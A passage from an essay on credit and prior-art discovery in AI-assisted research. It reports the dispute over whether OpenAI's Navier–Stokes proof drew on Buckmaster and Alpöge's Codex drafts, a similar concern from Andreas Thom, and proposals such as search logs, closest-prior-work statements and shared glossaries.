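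Buckmaster gives this account. Alpöge heard that someone had told OpenAI about his and Buckmaster's progress. On September 6, OpenAI staff told Buckmaster that an internal model had proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force. The mention of a force alarmed Buckmaster, who knew of almost nobody else taking that route and did not think a model would reach it in a few days from the problem statement alone. The pair had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When Buckmaster asked whether the model had used them, OpenAI staff said it did not look up user data, but they did not answer a further question about training. Buckmaster stresses that he does not know whether OpenAI used the drafts and is not accusing anyone.

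OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. Its staff heard a rumor that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and they set AI agents to work on all the open ones. Separate groups of agents tried to prove smoothness and to disprove it. The agents first found blowup for the Euler equations without a force, then solved Navier–Stokes with a force on September 5. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, and that the proofs differ significantly. It recognizes the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem.

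OpenAI also wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a later, stronger denial, in which OpenAI said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. That period covers the August breakthrough but not all of the pair's work together, which had gone on for most of a year.

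The two sides also disagree about authorship. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies trying to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster could lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, which Bubeck thought an Anthropic employee should not co-author.

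The force is weaker evidence of a leak than it first seems, because versions C and D mention a force and OpenAI says it gave its agents both versions. Both teams could also have drawn on the same published work, since OpenAI's agents could read a saved copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Charles Fefferman, author of the official problem statement, called the heroes of the story. Similar methods in the two proofs therefore wouldn't prove that one team had copied the other, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's denial.

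An anonymous researcher writing in the Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) distinguishes between using confidential drafts, hearing that a strategy looks promising, and finding it independently. The first would be a serious breach of confidentiality. The second would be unfair in a different way, because a company could act on a rumor with thousands of agents. The third would be legitimate. The researcher concludes that the public evidence cannot decide between them. An outsider would need records such as these:

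| Possible origin | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| **The model learned from the drafts in training** | The pair's product plans and privacy settings, the dates of their sessions, and records of which user data went into training |
| **Staff or agents opened the drafts** | Access logs for the pair's accounts |
| **A tip revealed the strategy** | Dated messages about the rumor, and all the prompts that staff gave the agents |
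| **The agents found the strategy themselves or in published work** | Complete agent logs, showing when the strategy first appeared and what the agents had read by then |

The pair's dated drafts can prove when they had an idea, but not whether anyone at OpenAI saw it. OpenAI holds most of the other records. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. An outside auditor could examine OpenAI's logs without publishing other users' data.

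Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports a similar concern from another mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden. He had discussed his research with ChatGPT for months before OpenAI's model Astra solved a related problem using an approach that he favored but most specialists did not. Thom asked whether his chats had entered the training data or been available to the system, and an OpenAI researcher said they had not. Thom does not claim to have proof, but he wants to know the basis for that answer. He had switched off training on his chats on June 29, but users can't verify that the setting works, and it does not cover earlier chats.

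Alignment researchers could face the same uncertainty, since some of the companies whose assistants they use also publish alignment research. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on Mastodon that researchers may now have reason to stop sharing promising directions. If they stopped, there would be less prior art to find, and more people would unknowingly duplicate one another's work.

### Search logs and statements of prior work

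Proposals for better records mostly concern published work, so they would not have settled the Navier–Stokes dispute. A *search log* lists the queries a researcher used, the collections searched, the date and the closest results. Software can save this automatically, so the main burden is the time a reviewer spends reading it. A reviewer could use the log to spot a weak search, such as one limited to the phrase "dissent-gated oversight". The log would not show a precedent in a collection that nobody searched, and a dishonest author could delete the query that found the source.

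*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed disclosures of AI use. In his own disclosure, Kretschmer says he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help compile the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. Readers can tell from this which parts to check, but not what the model searched or found.

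Readers can fairly easily check that a disclosure exists. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes opening every new arXiv submission in two branches of mathematics for five days and recording any statement about AI. To check that a disclosure is complete, readers would need the author's chats and search records.

Authors could also name the one to three closest prior papers and explain in a few sentences what is different. For dissent-gated oversight, the statement might be, "The halting rule is the same as in committee stopping, but we apply it to language-model agents." This might take an hour or two, mostly to read the papers. Chan's experience with related-work sections suggests that some authors would not read the papers, but a reviewer can check one specific comparison more easily than thirty loose references. Automated alignment researchers could add such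 a statement to their mini-papers with little extra work.

The requirement would discourage authors from leaving out a source they know, because they would have to make a false statement to do it. But it would miss most honest rediscoveries, because a researcher who has never heard of committee stopping will name some other paper as the closest.

### Later credit and shared glossaries

Some of these cases can be corrected by adding credit after publication, because thousands of readers together know more of the earlier work than one author does. A forum author can edit a post in minutes, and a preprint author can upload a new version, but correcting a conference or journal paper takes longer. The person who notices the overlap also has to read both papers closely and may have to challenge someone better known. This remedy fails when no reader remembers the older work. It also leaves existing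 citations to the newer version unchanged, so the papers containing them will keep sending readers to it.

A shared glossary could help with relabeling. Each entry would describe an idea in neutral words, list its names and earliest known source, and note any differences between versions. An assistant could add the other names to a search automatically. Editors would have to avoid merging ideas that only overlap, such as superposition and entanglement.

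Comparing every pair of terms in a glossary takes much longer as the glossary grows. A glossary of 300 terms has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, which would take about 7,500 hours to compare at ten minutes each. Editors could use software to pick out the most likely matches, but it would tend to miss matching ideas whose descriptions have little in common. A glossary also can't help when nobody has noticed a match, or when an author uses an idea under its usual name without citing the source.

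A search log and a statement of the closest prior work are probably worth the time they take for a three-month project. For thirty-minute experiments, it makes more sense to require the log and statement only for results someone wants to publish.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) suggest that mathematicians move away from an "ownership culture" centered on priority and publication records, and judge job candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examinations. That would reduce the reward for presenting an old idea as new, but researchers would still need references to earlier work. For example, someone who wants to use dissent-gated oversight needs to know how often the robotics group's five controllers agreed on the same mistake.
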